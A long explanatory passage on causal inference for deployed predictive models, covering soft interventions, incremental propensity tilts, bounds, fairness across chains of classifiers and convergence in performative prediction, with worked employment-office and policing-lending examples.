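An analyst who ignores the deployed model's predictions may become less accurate at predicting outcomes when that model is replaced. Suppose that each outcome is a function of the person's features, plus α times the prediction, plus noise, where α measures how strongly predictions influence outcomes. If the analyst learns to predict outcomes from features alone while one model is in use, replacing that model increases the analyst's average squared error by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

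### Three ways around the problem

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do determine M. Each has its own conditions, in addition to general requirements of the method such as stored predictions and an unchanged distribution of features.

Determining the effect from existing data takes the fewest further assumptions when the old predictions were partly random. For each kind of person, the old model must have had some chance of making every prediction that the new one will make. Some organisations already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. If the noise can take any value, their data can determine the effect of any new model. If its range is limited, the data can do this only for models whose predictions stay close to the old ones. But many organisations would refuse to randomise. A bank, for example, would have to charge similar customers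 different interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prohibits.

Randomness in the decision can also let the data determine the effect if predictions affect outcomes only through decisions. Caseworkers who sometimes depart from the rule would therefore provide useful data, as long as their reasons for departing from it are unrelated to keenness and the office records their decisions.

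Even if predictions contain no randomness, the data can determine their effect when the deployed model is overparameterised, meaning here that it is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose outcomes depend directly and linearly on a feature x, and the model predicts x². If the recorded outcomes follow x + 0.5x², the squared term must come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5. This inference requires the prediction's effect to be linear and to add to that of the features, and the analyst must know that the direct relationship is simple. If that relationship could be curved, the 0.5x² term might come from the feature instead.

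Discrete predictions can also make M identifiable if the features vary continuously. Suppose the office measured employment gaps in months and labelled everyone above twelve months "high risk". People with gaps of 11.9 and 12.1 months should be nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in outcomes at twelve months would show the label's effect. This is called a regression discontinuity design, a standard method in economics.

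The jump measures the label's effect for everyone only if that effect is the same whatever a person's features. Otherwise, it measures the effect only near the threshold. In the office's table, the course helps people with long gaps four times as much as it helps others, so an estimate from one end of the scale would be a poor guide to the other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing models gradually, because a forecast relies more on its assumptions the more the new model differs from the old one.

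### Simulations with census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on a census dataset for predicting income. The features, such as age, occupation and education, were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so they knew the true effect of each prediction. In the main experiments, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 200,000 training records, they fitted one model that used the predictions as an input and another that did not. They then tested both under a very different deployed model, trained on randomly shuffled labels.

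When the original predictions came from a deterministic linear model, including them as an input made the results worse. The fitted model put no weight on the features and a coefficient of 1 + α on the prediction, where α is the true coefficient. For example, it learned 1.5 when the true coefficient was 0.5. Its errors under the newly deployed model were large no matter how strong the true effect was.

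In three separate experiments, the researchers then changed how the original predictions were made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, adding squares and products of the features to the deployed model's inputs, or rounding its predictions. In each case, the model that used the predictions did as well as one trained directly on data from the new deployment, while the model that didn't use them did worse as α grew.

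Further tests fixed α at 0.5. A small amount of noise was enough to make the predictions useful. In a version with neural networks, the direct relationship had three hidden units, and including the predictions helped substantially once the deployed network had more than three. With 5,000 records, errors grew and varied more as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones.

The simulated outcomes followed the equations that the theorems assume. The experiments therefore show that ordinary machine learning can recover the effect of predictions when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in real institutions.

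### Collecting more informative data

The easiest remedy is to record more data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend storing every prediction alongside the outcome, and they note that public benchmark datasets rarely include both. The employment office should also store each decision and, if it can, the reasons for it. If caseworkers had rated each client's keenness before assigning places, the office could have compared trained and untrained clients who were equally keen. That comparison requires both trained and untrained clients at each level of keenness, so the ratings would not help if caseworkers had trained all the keen clients and no others.

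A lottery solves both problems for the people it covers. If the office has only 300 training places for the 500 people with long gaps, it can assign them by lot at no extra cost. After a year, the rates would be about 0.40 with training and 0.60 without if the course works, but about 0.56 in both groups if it has no effect. Chance would rarely produce a 20-point difference between groups this large.

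If the office has enough places for everyone with a long gap, it would have to withhold some to hold a lottery. If the course works, denying places to 50 people at random would leave about ten more of them unemployed. With a more detailed score, the office could limit the lottery to people close to the threshold, where the right decision is least clear. That would probably do less harm, but it would show the effect only for those people.

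Experiments on other variables can sometimes replace an experiment on the decision itself. Correa and Bareinboim (2020) imagine a city that plans to let people borrow a larger share of a home's price, depending on the property. To forecast how many borrowers will keep up their payments, the city combines four pieces:

- its own data on which kinds of properties people buy
- the new lending rule
- the amounts people borrow at each permitted share, from a second city that randomised the credit histories that lenders saw
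- repayments for each amount and type of property, from a third city that set loan amounts by a formula

None of these sources would be enough on its own. The third city's policy was a soft intervention, which shows that an experiment can be useful without being fully random. But the calculation depends on the graph correctly showing which mechanisms the cities share.

### Tilting the old rule instead of replacing it

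If an organisation can't experiment, it can ask a more modest question. Edward Kennedy proposed incremental propensity-score interventions in 2019. They multiply each person's odds of treatment by a number δ instead of setting a new probability. If π is the old probability of treatment for people with certain features, Schmidt and Wikle give the new one as

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

When π is 0 or 1, q equals π, so the intervention never requires a decision without precedent, even when some people had no chance of treatment.

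The neighbouring office could use this method. Doubling everyone's odds of training would raise the training rate among people without long gaps but leave it at zero among people with long gaps. The forecast is a single number, 0.436, compared with the current rate of 0.44. But the office would still learn nothing about what training would do for people with long gaps, which is what it most needs to know.

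Tilting does not remove hidden common causes either, but a small change limits the error they can cause. The table shows the first office under different values of δ. Its last two columns correspond to the two stories at the start of this section.

| New way of deciding | Trained, no long gap | Trained, long gap | Unemployment if the course works | Unemployment if it is useless for long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
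| Old practice (δ = 1) | 40% | 20% | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Double the odds (δ = 2) | 57% | 33% | 0.402 | 0.416 |
| Five times the odds (δ = 5) | 77% | 56% | 0.375 | 0.411 |
| The office's rule | 0% | 100% | 0.350 | 0.430 |

The old records give the same forecast, shown in the fourth column, whichever story is true. If caseworkers chose keen people, that forecast is wrong by about one percentage point when the odds double and by eight under the office's rule.

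Schmidt and Wikle also propose a power tilt, which raises the odds of treatment to a power instead of multiplying them. A power above 1 concentrates treatment on people already more likely than not to receive it, while a power below 1 moves everyone's chances towards one half.

### Settling for bounds

An organisation that still needs an answer about the original rule can calculate the lowest and highest unemployment rates that fit its records. Suppose that, at the first office, something unrecorded may have influenced choices among people with long gaps. Of the 100 who had training, 40 stayed unemployed. Nobody knows how the other 400 would have done with training, so anywhere from 0 to 400 of them could have stayed unemployed. Adding the 150 unemployed people expected in the other group gives between 190 and 590 unemployed people in 1,000.

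The range shrinks considerably if the office assumes that the course harms nobody. Of the 400 untrained people, the 160 who found work without the course would also have found it with the course, so at most 240 could have stayed unemployed even with the course. The table gives the range for each situation, ignoring sampling error.

| Problem with the records | No further assumption | Course harms nobody |
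|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a long gap ever had training | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Hidden common cause among people with long gaps | 0.19 to 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Hidden common cause in both groups | 0.13 to 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.57 |

The second row is most useful to the first office. If the course harms nobody and choices among people without long gaps were random, the rule can raise unemployment by at most one percentage point, from 0.42 to 0.43, and might lower it a lot. The upper limit is the true rate in the story where caseworkers chose keen people.

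*Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (Saporta, 2026) calls limits of this kind hard bounds. They cover one outcome at a time and do not indicate which values inside the range are more plausible. The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior distribution over the possible hidden causes and updates it with the records. The calculation sorts people into a finite number of types. In the office, there would be four types, based on how people respond to training: those who find work either way, those who stay unemployed either way, those whom the course helps and those whom it harms.

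Earlier Bayesian methods required every variable in the model to have finitely many values. Saporta requires this only of variables in the same hidden-cause group as the decision and of their direct causes. Other outcomes, such as later income, can be continuous. In one test with 1,000 simulated records and a true value of about 1.00, the method gave a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.20.

Saporta also explains how to extend the method to soft interventions. The analyst redraws the arrows into the decision and uses the new rule to generate decisions in the simulation, as long as the new graph has no cycles and the rule makes no decision that was impossible before. The paper's experiments cover only hard interventions, so they do not test this extension.

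Bayesian bounds are narrower than hard bounds partly because the prior adds information. Where the records fit two explanations equally well, the prior determines the weight of each, and more records of the same kind do not reduce its influence. The neighbouring office has never trained anyone with a long gap, so a Bayesian interval for the effect on this group there would mostly reflect the prior.

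## What happens when one deployed model feeds data to another?

A deployed model's decisions can change the records that another organisation's model uses. Hu and colleagues give the example of a city that deploys a model to allocate police and a bank that uses arrest records to decide on loans. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrest records. Because of historical segregation, neighbourhoods differ in racial composition, so a new patrol rule can change the racial gap in lending even if the bank keeps the same model.

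The bank could train a fair model on its existing records, but these reflect the old patrols. It could also wait for the city to deploy its model and for new arrest records to accumulate. With several models in a chain, that could take too long. Hu and colleagues instead treat each deployment as a soft intervention and calculate the records that the bank will see.

### Two fair models that are unfair together

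Suppose the employment office's 1,000 jobseekers are 500 women and 500 men, and 350 of the women but 150 of the men have long employment gaps. Caseworkers treat women and men alike, and the course works equally well for both. A bank uses a model to refuse loans to people who took the course and were still unemployed a year later. If the bank applied the model to the old records, it would refuse 8.6% of women and 9.4% of men, a small difference.

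The office then finds the money to train everyone. This rule treats women and men the same, but the bank's model now refuses 35.5% of women and 29.5% of men. Being unemployed after training used to be rare in both groups, partly because caseworkers trained few people with long gaps. Once everyone is trained, it is as common as unemployment, and women have more long gaps.

| Who gets training | Trained (women / men) | Refused a loan (women / men) | Unemployed (women / men) |
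|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choice | 26% / 34% | 8.6% / 9.4% | 47.6% / 36.4% |
| Everyone | 100% / 100% | 35.5% / 29.5% | 35.5% / 29.5% |
| A random half | 50% / 50% | 17.8% / 14.8% | 43.3% / 34.3% |
| Everyone with a long gap | 70% / 30% | 28.0% / 12.0% | 37.0% / 33.0% |

Zhang's *Causality-based Fair Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Making* describes the same sequence in general terms. An analyst collects data, trains two classifiers that are each fair on the data, and deploys them. The first classifier stays fair, but the second becomes unfair because the first one's decisions change its inputs.

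### Fairness as a total effect

Hu and colleagues measure unfairness by the total effect of a protected attribute S, such as race or sex, on each decision. For the second decision D₂, with classifiers h₁ and h₂ both deployed, this is

T(h₂) = P(D₂ = 1; do(S = s⁺), h₁, h₂) − P(D₂ = 1; do(S = s⁻), h₁, h₂)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two values of the attribute. A classifier counts as fair if T lies between −τ and τ, and τ is often 0.05.

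The formula uses a hard intervention on S to compare two populations that differ in the protected attribute and in everything it causes. Soft interventions describe the decisions in both populations. If the decisions also had hard interventions, everyone would get the same loan decision and T would be zero whatever model the bank used.

Hu and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph causes S. If there are also no hidden common causes, setting S gives the same result as observing it. T is then the difference in approval rates between the two groups, and nobody needs to work out what changing a person's race would mean. Zhang therefore equates a total effect of zero with demographic parity, also called statistical parity.

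The total effect includes every causal path from the attribute to the decision, even paths that many people would accept. For a job that requires physical strength, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) treats strength-test scores as admissible. The question is then whether predictions still depend on the protected attribute when a hard intervention fixes those scores. Hu and colleagues' method can also use other causal definitions of fairness, provided the effects involved can be determined from the data.

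Their method requires every decision in the chain to meet its own limit, which is reasonable for loans but can be counterproductive when the decision is who gets help. The office's original rule trains 70% of women and 30% of men, a 40-point difference that far exceeds a five-point limit. Yet it leaves the smallest gap in unemployment between women and men, four points, compared with nine if the same 500 places go to people at random. A rule that met the limit and used only gaps in work history could train people with long gaps at a rate at most 12.5 percentage points above the rate for everyone else.

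### Calculating the second model's error and fairness

In the policing example, let S be a person's race, X₁ their neighbourhood, D₁ the patrol decision, X₂ the number of arrests on record and D₂ the loan decision. Neighbourhood depends on race, and arrests depend on neighbourhood and patrols. Patrols used to depend on race and neighbourhood, and loans used to depend on arrests. The new patrol model h₁ uses only X₁, and the new loan model h₂ uses only X₂.

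To find the bank's error rate after both deployments, Hu and colleagues first need the new distribution of arrests. They derive it from autonomy and two other properties of interventions: an intervention replaces its target's conditional distribution, and it does not change variables that the target does not affect.

1. Loan decisions do not affect arrests, so the analyst can ignore h₂.
2. The analyst splits the distribution of arrests by neighbourhood and patrol decision.
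3. By autonomy, arrests in a given neighbourhood with given patrols follow the old distribution, P(x₂ | x₁, d₁).
4. Patrols do not affect which neighbourhood a person lives in, so P(x₁) also stays the same.
5. The new rule h₁(x₁) replaces the old probabilities of patrol decisions.

The result is

P(x₂; h₁) = Σ P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, D₁ = h₁(x₁))

with the sum over neighbourhoods. This is the replacement formula applied to arrests. The bank's error rate is then

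R(h₂) = Σ P(x₂; h₁) × P(old loan decision differs from h₂(x₂) | x₂)

with the sum over numbers of arrests.

For fairness, the analyst starts from the neighbourhoods where each racial group lives and follows the same chain:

P(D₂ = 1; do(s), h₁, h₂) = Σ P(x₁ | s) × P(x₂ | x₁, D₁ = h₁(x₁)) × h₂(x₂)

with the sum over neighbourhoods and arrests, and h₂(x₂) equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The employment office's chain works the same way. If everyone is trained, the refusal rate for women is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.355.

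If features are continuous, the sums become integrals that are hard to compute. Hu and colleagues avoid computing them by reweighting old records. Suppose extra patrols used to go to half of all similar neighbourhoods, but to 80% of those with a particular number of arrests. If the new rule sends extra patrols to all such neighbourhoods, a record with that number of arrests gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The analyst then needs only the probabilities of past decisions, which are easier to estimate than a full distribution of arrests. The method still requires overlap.

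### Training with smooth functions

Training a classifier means searching for parameters that reduce its error. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, so an optimisation program can't use the error rate to decide how to adjust them. The standard solution is to replace the jump between right and wrong with a smooth surrogate function φ, often the logistic function.

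In a chain of classifiers, each one needs its own surrogate, and the surrogates are multiplied together. The bank's error depends on both the patrol rule and the loan rule, so its smoothed loss contains terms such as φ(h₂) × φ(−h₁). Training minimises the sum of the smoothed losses while keeping each smoothed unfairness measure within a limit.

These limits apply to a smoothed version of the measure that people care about. Suppose a score above zero means extra patrols, and the patrol model gives a neighbourhood a score of 2. The exact formula gives extra patrols a weight of 1 and no extra patrols a weight of 0. With a logistic surrogate scaled to equal 1 at a score of zero, the weights are about 3.07 and 0.18, which are not probabilities. A limit of 0.05 on the smoothed measure therefore may not correspond to 0.05 on the real one, and Hu and colleagues advise trying several values.

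The patrol rule changes which arrest records the bank sees, so if the losses are summed, the optimiser may also choose patrols partly because they make old loan decisions easier to reproduce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering. A city would probably not want to allocate police for that reason.

### What the excess-risk theorem covers

Multiplying several surrogates could in principle compound their errors. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of surrogates, it does not:

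ψ(R(hₖ) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(hₖ) − R_φ\*

Here R is the error rate after deployment, R_φ is its smoothed version, and the starred values are the lowest possible values of each. The function ψ never decreases, so if R_φ approaches its minimum, R does too. The bound has the same form as the known result for a single classifier, no matter how long the chain is.

The theorem covers the problem without fairness constraints. Hu and colleagues write that it extends easily if the constraints become penalties in the loss. But a fair classifier will usually have a higher loss than the best unconstrained one, so the right-hand side stays above zero and the bound may be uninformative. The theorem also doesn't show that a classifier that meets the smoothed fairness limit meets the real one.

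The minimum loss may be unattainable. The proof in *Fair Multiple Decision Making Through Soft Interventions (Supplementary File)* (2020) minimises the loss separately for every combination of race, neighbourhood and arrests, so the ideal patrol decision can depend on arrests that happen only after the patrols. No real patrol model has that information. The theorem also does not guarantee that an optimiser will find the minimum when the problem is non-convex and so may have several low points.

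### Separate, serial and joint training

Hu and colleagues compare three ways of training two fair classifiers. Separate training fits each one to the old data. Serial training fits the first classifier, calculates the distribution that deploying it would produce, and fits the second to that distribution. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the sum of their losses.

The experiments used two datasets. One has 10,000 synthetic records generated from a graph written for the paper. The other is Adult, a census dataset, which had 101,472 records after oversampling to balance the classes. The Adult experiment treats age as the protected attribute and type of employer and income as the two decisions. Neither is really a decision that an institution makes about a person, so the experiment tests the calculation more than any plausible deployment.

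To simulate deployment, the researchers applied the first classifier to test data and used the causal graph to regenerate everything downstream, including the correct labels for the second classifier. The table shows the second classifier's results, with an unfairness limit of 0.05 on the synthetic data and 0.10 on Adult.

| Second classifier | No constraint | Separate | Serial | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
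| Synthetic: unfairness in training | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic: unfairness after deployment | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic: accuracy after deployment | 90.0% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Adult: unfairness in training | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adult: unfairness after deployment | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adult: accuracy after deployment | 77.1% | 73.3% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

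On both datasets, separate training met the limit in training but broke it after deployment. The two methods based on soft interventions met it at both stages. They were more accurate than separate training on the synthetic data but about four points less accurate on Adult.

In another test on the synthetic data, Hu and colleagues varied the constraints and kept only pairs in which both classifiers stayed within the 0.05 limit in training. They then simulated deployment on the training data itself, so that differences between samples could not explain the results. The second classifier broke the limit in 71.43% of the separately trained pairs and in none of the serially or jointly trained pairs. They do not report how many pairs they tested, and the number could be small, since 71.43% is five sevenths.

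Joint training was about two points less accurate than serial training on the synthetic data and half a point more accurate on Adult. In theory, joint training can do better because it can adjust an upstream model to help a downstream one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the problems were too small to show this advantage. Hu's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Long-term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2023), reports the same experiments and still leaves larger ones to future work.

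Serial training is also easier to organise. The bank needs to know the city's new patrol rule and how patrols affect arrests, but the city doesn't need to change its model to suit the bank. Each step is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Joint training is non-convex and would require the two institutions to agree on a common objective.

### If the graph is wrong

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Hu and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that the method needs a causal graph in advance and that the paper doesn't show how the choice of graph affects the results. For the Adult dataset, an algorithm inferred the graph from the data. Training and simulated deployment both used that graph, so an error in it would not have shown up in the table.

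A later study, *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), suggests that the choice of graph can matter a great deal. It fits two different structural causal models to the same lending data, as if two loan officers held different beliefs about what causes what. The models ranked applicants about equally well, but with the same approval threshold, their decisions differed for 65 of 300 applicants and led to different conclusions about fairness.

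Some methods need only part of the graph. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) gives conditions under which the data determine a fairness measure even when the direction of some arrows is unknown. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* works with a partly known graph over clusters of variables. Both concern the predictions of a single model. In a chain of models, the unknown arrows could include those that carry one model's effects to the next.

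The same reviewer thought it unrealistic to assume that the unobserved factors are independent. If police commanders used to send patrols where they had heard of unrecorded trouble, that trouble would be a hidden common cause of patrols and arrests. The bank would then train its model for the wrong distribution. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose using the σ-calculus to find the cases where the data still determine the answer.

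The reviewer also wanted more than one real dataset, and another asked for a larger experiment to separate serial from joint training. According to the meta-review of Hu and colleagues' paper, the authors' reply persuaded the reviewers to raise their scores and support acceptance.

### When old labels change their meaning

The formula for the second classifier's error also implicitly assumes that the distribution of labels given the classifier's inputs stays the same after deployment. This is safe if the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, as they do in the policing example and in the experiments with separate and serial training. But the general method lets a classifier use any subset of the features, which may leave out some of those causes.

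Suppose the bank's loan officers used to approve 90% of applicants without a long employment gap and 50% of those with one. The bank fits a model whose only input is whether an applicant took the course. In the old records, 200 of the 300 trained people had no long gap, so the officers would have approved 230 of them, or 77%. Once the office trains exactly the people with long gaps, the officers would approve only 50% of trained people, and their approval rate for untrained people would rise from 67% to 90%. The rates change because different people take the course, even though the officers' standards stay the same.

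Applying the σ-calculus would reveal the mistake, because a path runs from training through the employment gap to the loan decision, and conditioning on the model's input does not block it. If the bank has data on employment gaps, it can estimate the officers' decisions from all their causes and then average over the new mix of people. The fairness calculation does not have this problem because it uses the new decisions, not the old labels.

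### Other kinds of chain

One reviewer asked Hu and colleagues to narrow their claim to be first, because others had already studied combinations of fair classifiers. Much of that work concerns pipelines, where each stage rejects some people and the next considers only those who remain. In the setting Hu and colleagues study, everyone remains but people's features change.

Similarly, a pipeline of models can produce an unfair final result even if each model is fair alone, as shown by earlier work summarised in *From Models to Systems* (2024). For example, suppose two tests would each pass half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men. If the tests always agree about these women and always disagree about these men, half of the women pass both tests and none of the men do. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) states the general point as "fairness does not compose" and credits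 Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento with stating it most explicitly.

Measuring outcomes at each stage can show where a gap between groups arises. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) does this for simulated hiring by AI agents, in which a screening committee passes candidates to an executive committee. It records the gap in pass rates at the first stage and the gap in success among candidates who reach the second. In the policing example, an auditor could compare patrols, arrests and loans by racial group, because comparing loans alone would not show whether the gap began with the city or the bank.

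Models can also form a chain when one developer builds on another's model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trained image classifiers with a fairness constraint and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on new data. Fine-tuning could undo the original constraint, but the constraint still affected how much accuracy the later developer had to give up to meet its own fairness goal. This effect passes through the model's internal features, whereas patrols affect loans by changing the population's records. A soft intervention on the patrol decision represents only the effect through records.

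Such chains also matter in law. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, analysed 15 civil enforcement actions in the United States and listed "cascading algorithmic bias" among five gaps in current research. In one case, homeowners allege that State Farm's algorithms predicted more fraud among Black policyholders and so subjected them to greater scrutiny. If closer scrutiny uncovers more irregularities, any later model that uses those findings will have the same problem the bank has with its arrest records.

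To calculate such effects in advance, the bank would need to know that the city is changing its patrols, what the new rule is, and how past patrols affected arrests. Organisations may not share this information. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a developer typically knows its direct suppliers but not everything further up the chain. A bank that buys arrest data from a broker might not learn about the new patrol rule until after the loan gap has changed.

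## What happens when the same model is used again and again?

Decisions based on a model can also affect the data it later receives. Banks score the same customers each time they apply for credit, and some jobseekers register with the employment office year after year. The office's last decision about these people affects the features its model uses next time. The office's earlier forecasts left out this effect by assuming that the mix of people who register stays the same.

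### Unrolling the graph over time

Suppose work near the office is seasonal, so all 1,000 jobseekers register again every year. Those who found no work in the past year now have a long gap, and the others do not. Training works as well as before. If u is the share of people with long gaps at the start of a year, the office's rule leads to an unemployment rate of

0.40 × u + 0.30 × (1 − u) = 0.30 + 0.10 × u

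and this rate becomes the share with long gaps at the start of the next year.

| Who gets training each year | Unemployed, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Places, year 1 | Places, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choice | 0.420 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 300 | 320 |
| Nobody | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.431 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.325 | 0.299 | 0.295 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone with a long gap | 0.350 | 0.335 | 0.334 | 500 | 335 |

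A one-year forecast would overstate how many extra places the rule needs in later years. Fewer people have long gaps after the first year, so by the third year the rule needs only 15 more places than the caseworkers would use.

An analyst can draw this process by copying X, D and Y for each year and adding an arrow from each year's outcome to the next year's employment gap. The unrolled graph has no cycles because every arrow between years points forward in time. Deployment is the same soft intervention on D in every copy, and the replacement formula still applies, with one new factor for each year.

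But estimating the result from old records becomes harder each year. When the office reweights its records, a trained person with a long gap counts five times. Someone who had a long gap and training three years in a row would count 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times, and there would be few such people.

In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) proposed graphs of this kind as a common framework for research on long-term fairness. They write deployment as do(f_T → π), where a policy π replaces the function f_T that produced past decisions. In their basic model, a protected attribute such as race can affect the features, the decisions and the way features change. Suppose one group starts with higher scores and only people above a threshold get a benefit. If getting the benefit raises a person's score and being refused lowers it, the gap between the groups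 may grow even though everyone faces the same threshold. The office's rule tends to narrow such gaps because it helps the people who are behind.

Creager and colleagues tested their approach on a 2018 lending model by Lydia Liu and others, in which repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They first used simulated records from a profit-maximising bank to estimate how much the bank would earn with other credit-score thresholds. Doubly robust estimates were more accurate than regression estimates for both groups of borrowers. Regression did worst at low thresholds, because the bank had rarely lent to people with low scores.

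Creager and colleagues then ran one lending policy for several rounds under two deliberately wrong assumptions. One version set the thresholds using repayment rates pooled across groups, and the other used the pooled rates to generate the repayments. The bank's forecast profit changed little, but the forecast changes in each group's credit scores were more sensitive, especially in the second version. A simulator that predicts profits well may therefore still be wrong about changes in borrowers' credit scores.

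### Long-term fairness as a path-specific effect

*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) uses an unrolled graph to train a model that should stay fair over time. Like the earlier work on chains of models, it combines a hard intervention on the protected attribute S with soft interventions on the decisions.

Their measure of fairness is a path-specific effect, which is the effect of changing S when the change can travel only along chosen arrows. To calculate it, the analyst gives some arrows one value of S and the remaining arrows another. In their main example, with n steps and a model with parameters θ, the chance of a positive final decision is

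Σ P(x₁ | s⁺) × P_θ(d₁ | x₁, s⁻) × P(x₂ | x₁, d₁) × … × P_θ(Dₙ = 1 | xₙ, s⁻)

The first features come from group s⁺, but the model treats the person as a member of group s⁻ in every decision. Subtracting the same sum with s⁻ in the first factor gives the long-term gap, which measures how much the groups' unequal starting points still affect the last decision through features and earlier decisions. The short-term gap measures how much each decision would change if the model received a different value of S with the same features.

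Suppose again that 70% of women and 30% of men at the employment office start with long gaps in employment. The rule ignores gender, so its short-term gap is zero. Women's training rate is 40 percentage points higher than men's in the first year, 4 points higher in the second and 0.4 points higher in the third. This difference shrinks so quickly because, under the rule, people with long gaps are only 10 points more likely than others to start the next year with one. If nobody had training, they would be 30 points more likely, and the difference between the shares of women and men with long gaps would shrink from 40 points to 12 and then to 3.6.

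### Repeated risk minimisation

Hu and Zhang want to minimise prediction errors while keeping both gaps within limits. This problem is hard to solve directly because θ appears in every decision along the path. They therefore replace the yes-or-no decisions with smooth functions and turn the limits into penalties. They then minimise a weighted sum of losses for prediction errors, long-term unfairness and short-term unfairness. The two unfairness losses are averages over populations that the model itself helps to produce, so the weighted sum is a form of performative risk. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that a penalty allows some violation of the original limit.

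They minimise this sum by repeated risk minimisation, a method from the original *Performative Prediction* paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020):

1. Fit a model to the existing data.
2. Find the population that results from deploying it.
3. Fit a new model to that population, treating the population as fixed.
4. Repeat until the model stops changing.

An organisation could do this by deploying each model in turn, but Hu and Zhang do it in simulation before any deployment. Each round of retraining simulates the entire sequence of decisions from the same starting population, so rounds of retraining are different from steps in time. This fits the distribution map, which assumes that the distribution depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones. That assumption would fail if an office deployed a new model each year and the same people kept coming back, because their employment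 histories would reflect the earlier models.

### When retraining converges

Refitting a model repeatedly can make its predictions alternate instead of settling. Suppose the employment office gets 1,000 new jobseekers each year, half of them with long gaps, and refits its model annually while keeping the threshold at 0.5. People with long gaps first score 0.56 and get training, so only 40% of them stay unemployed. The refitted model scores people with long gaps at 0.40, and the office stops training them. Their unemployment rate rises to 0.60, the next model scores them at 0.60, and training resumes. Overall unemployment alternates between 0.35 and 0.45 for as long as the office continues this way.

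The threshold causes the problem because a tiny change in the score can reverse the decision. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose caseworkers instead trained a percentage of people equal to their score, such as 56% of those with a score of 0.56. The unemployment rate among people with long gaps would then be 0.60 − 0.20 × score. Retraining would change their score from 0.56 to 0.488, then 0.502, then 0.4995, approaching 0.50, where the forecast is correct.

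Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but retraining may not find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the population can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum that moves little when the data change.

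Each round multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if ε reaches γ/β, or if the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature.

Hu and Zhang invert this condition, printing ε < β/γ instead of ε < γ/β, and repeat the error in their own theorem. Under these definitions β is never smaller than γ, so the printed limit is at least 1 when it should be at most 1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the printed condition allows a sensitivity of up to 2, but convergence is guaranteed only below 0.5.

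With the fraction corrected, Hu and Zhang's theorem requires 2mc(n − 1) < γ/β. The constant c limits how strongly a change in the model can affect the next features through its decisions, and m is the largest distance between two sets of feature values. The left-hand side grows with the number of steps n, so a longer horizon requires weaker feedback. Hu and Zhang write that their criterion may be hard to meet in practice, and the corrected version is even stricter. In their experiments, retraining did converge when the feedback was reasonably weak.

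Later work relaxes some of the original requirements. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues also train on data from earlier rounds, which makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems and often faster. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the population depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so two networks with different parameters but identical predictions produce the same population.

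### Stable and optimal models

If retraining converges, the resulting model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the population this model produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the population it would itself produce. A model can be stable without being optimal, and vice versa.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either −1 or +1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so raising the predicted probability of heads also raises the true one. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

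Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83, although the true probability is then 0.77. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

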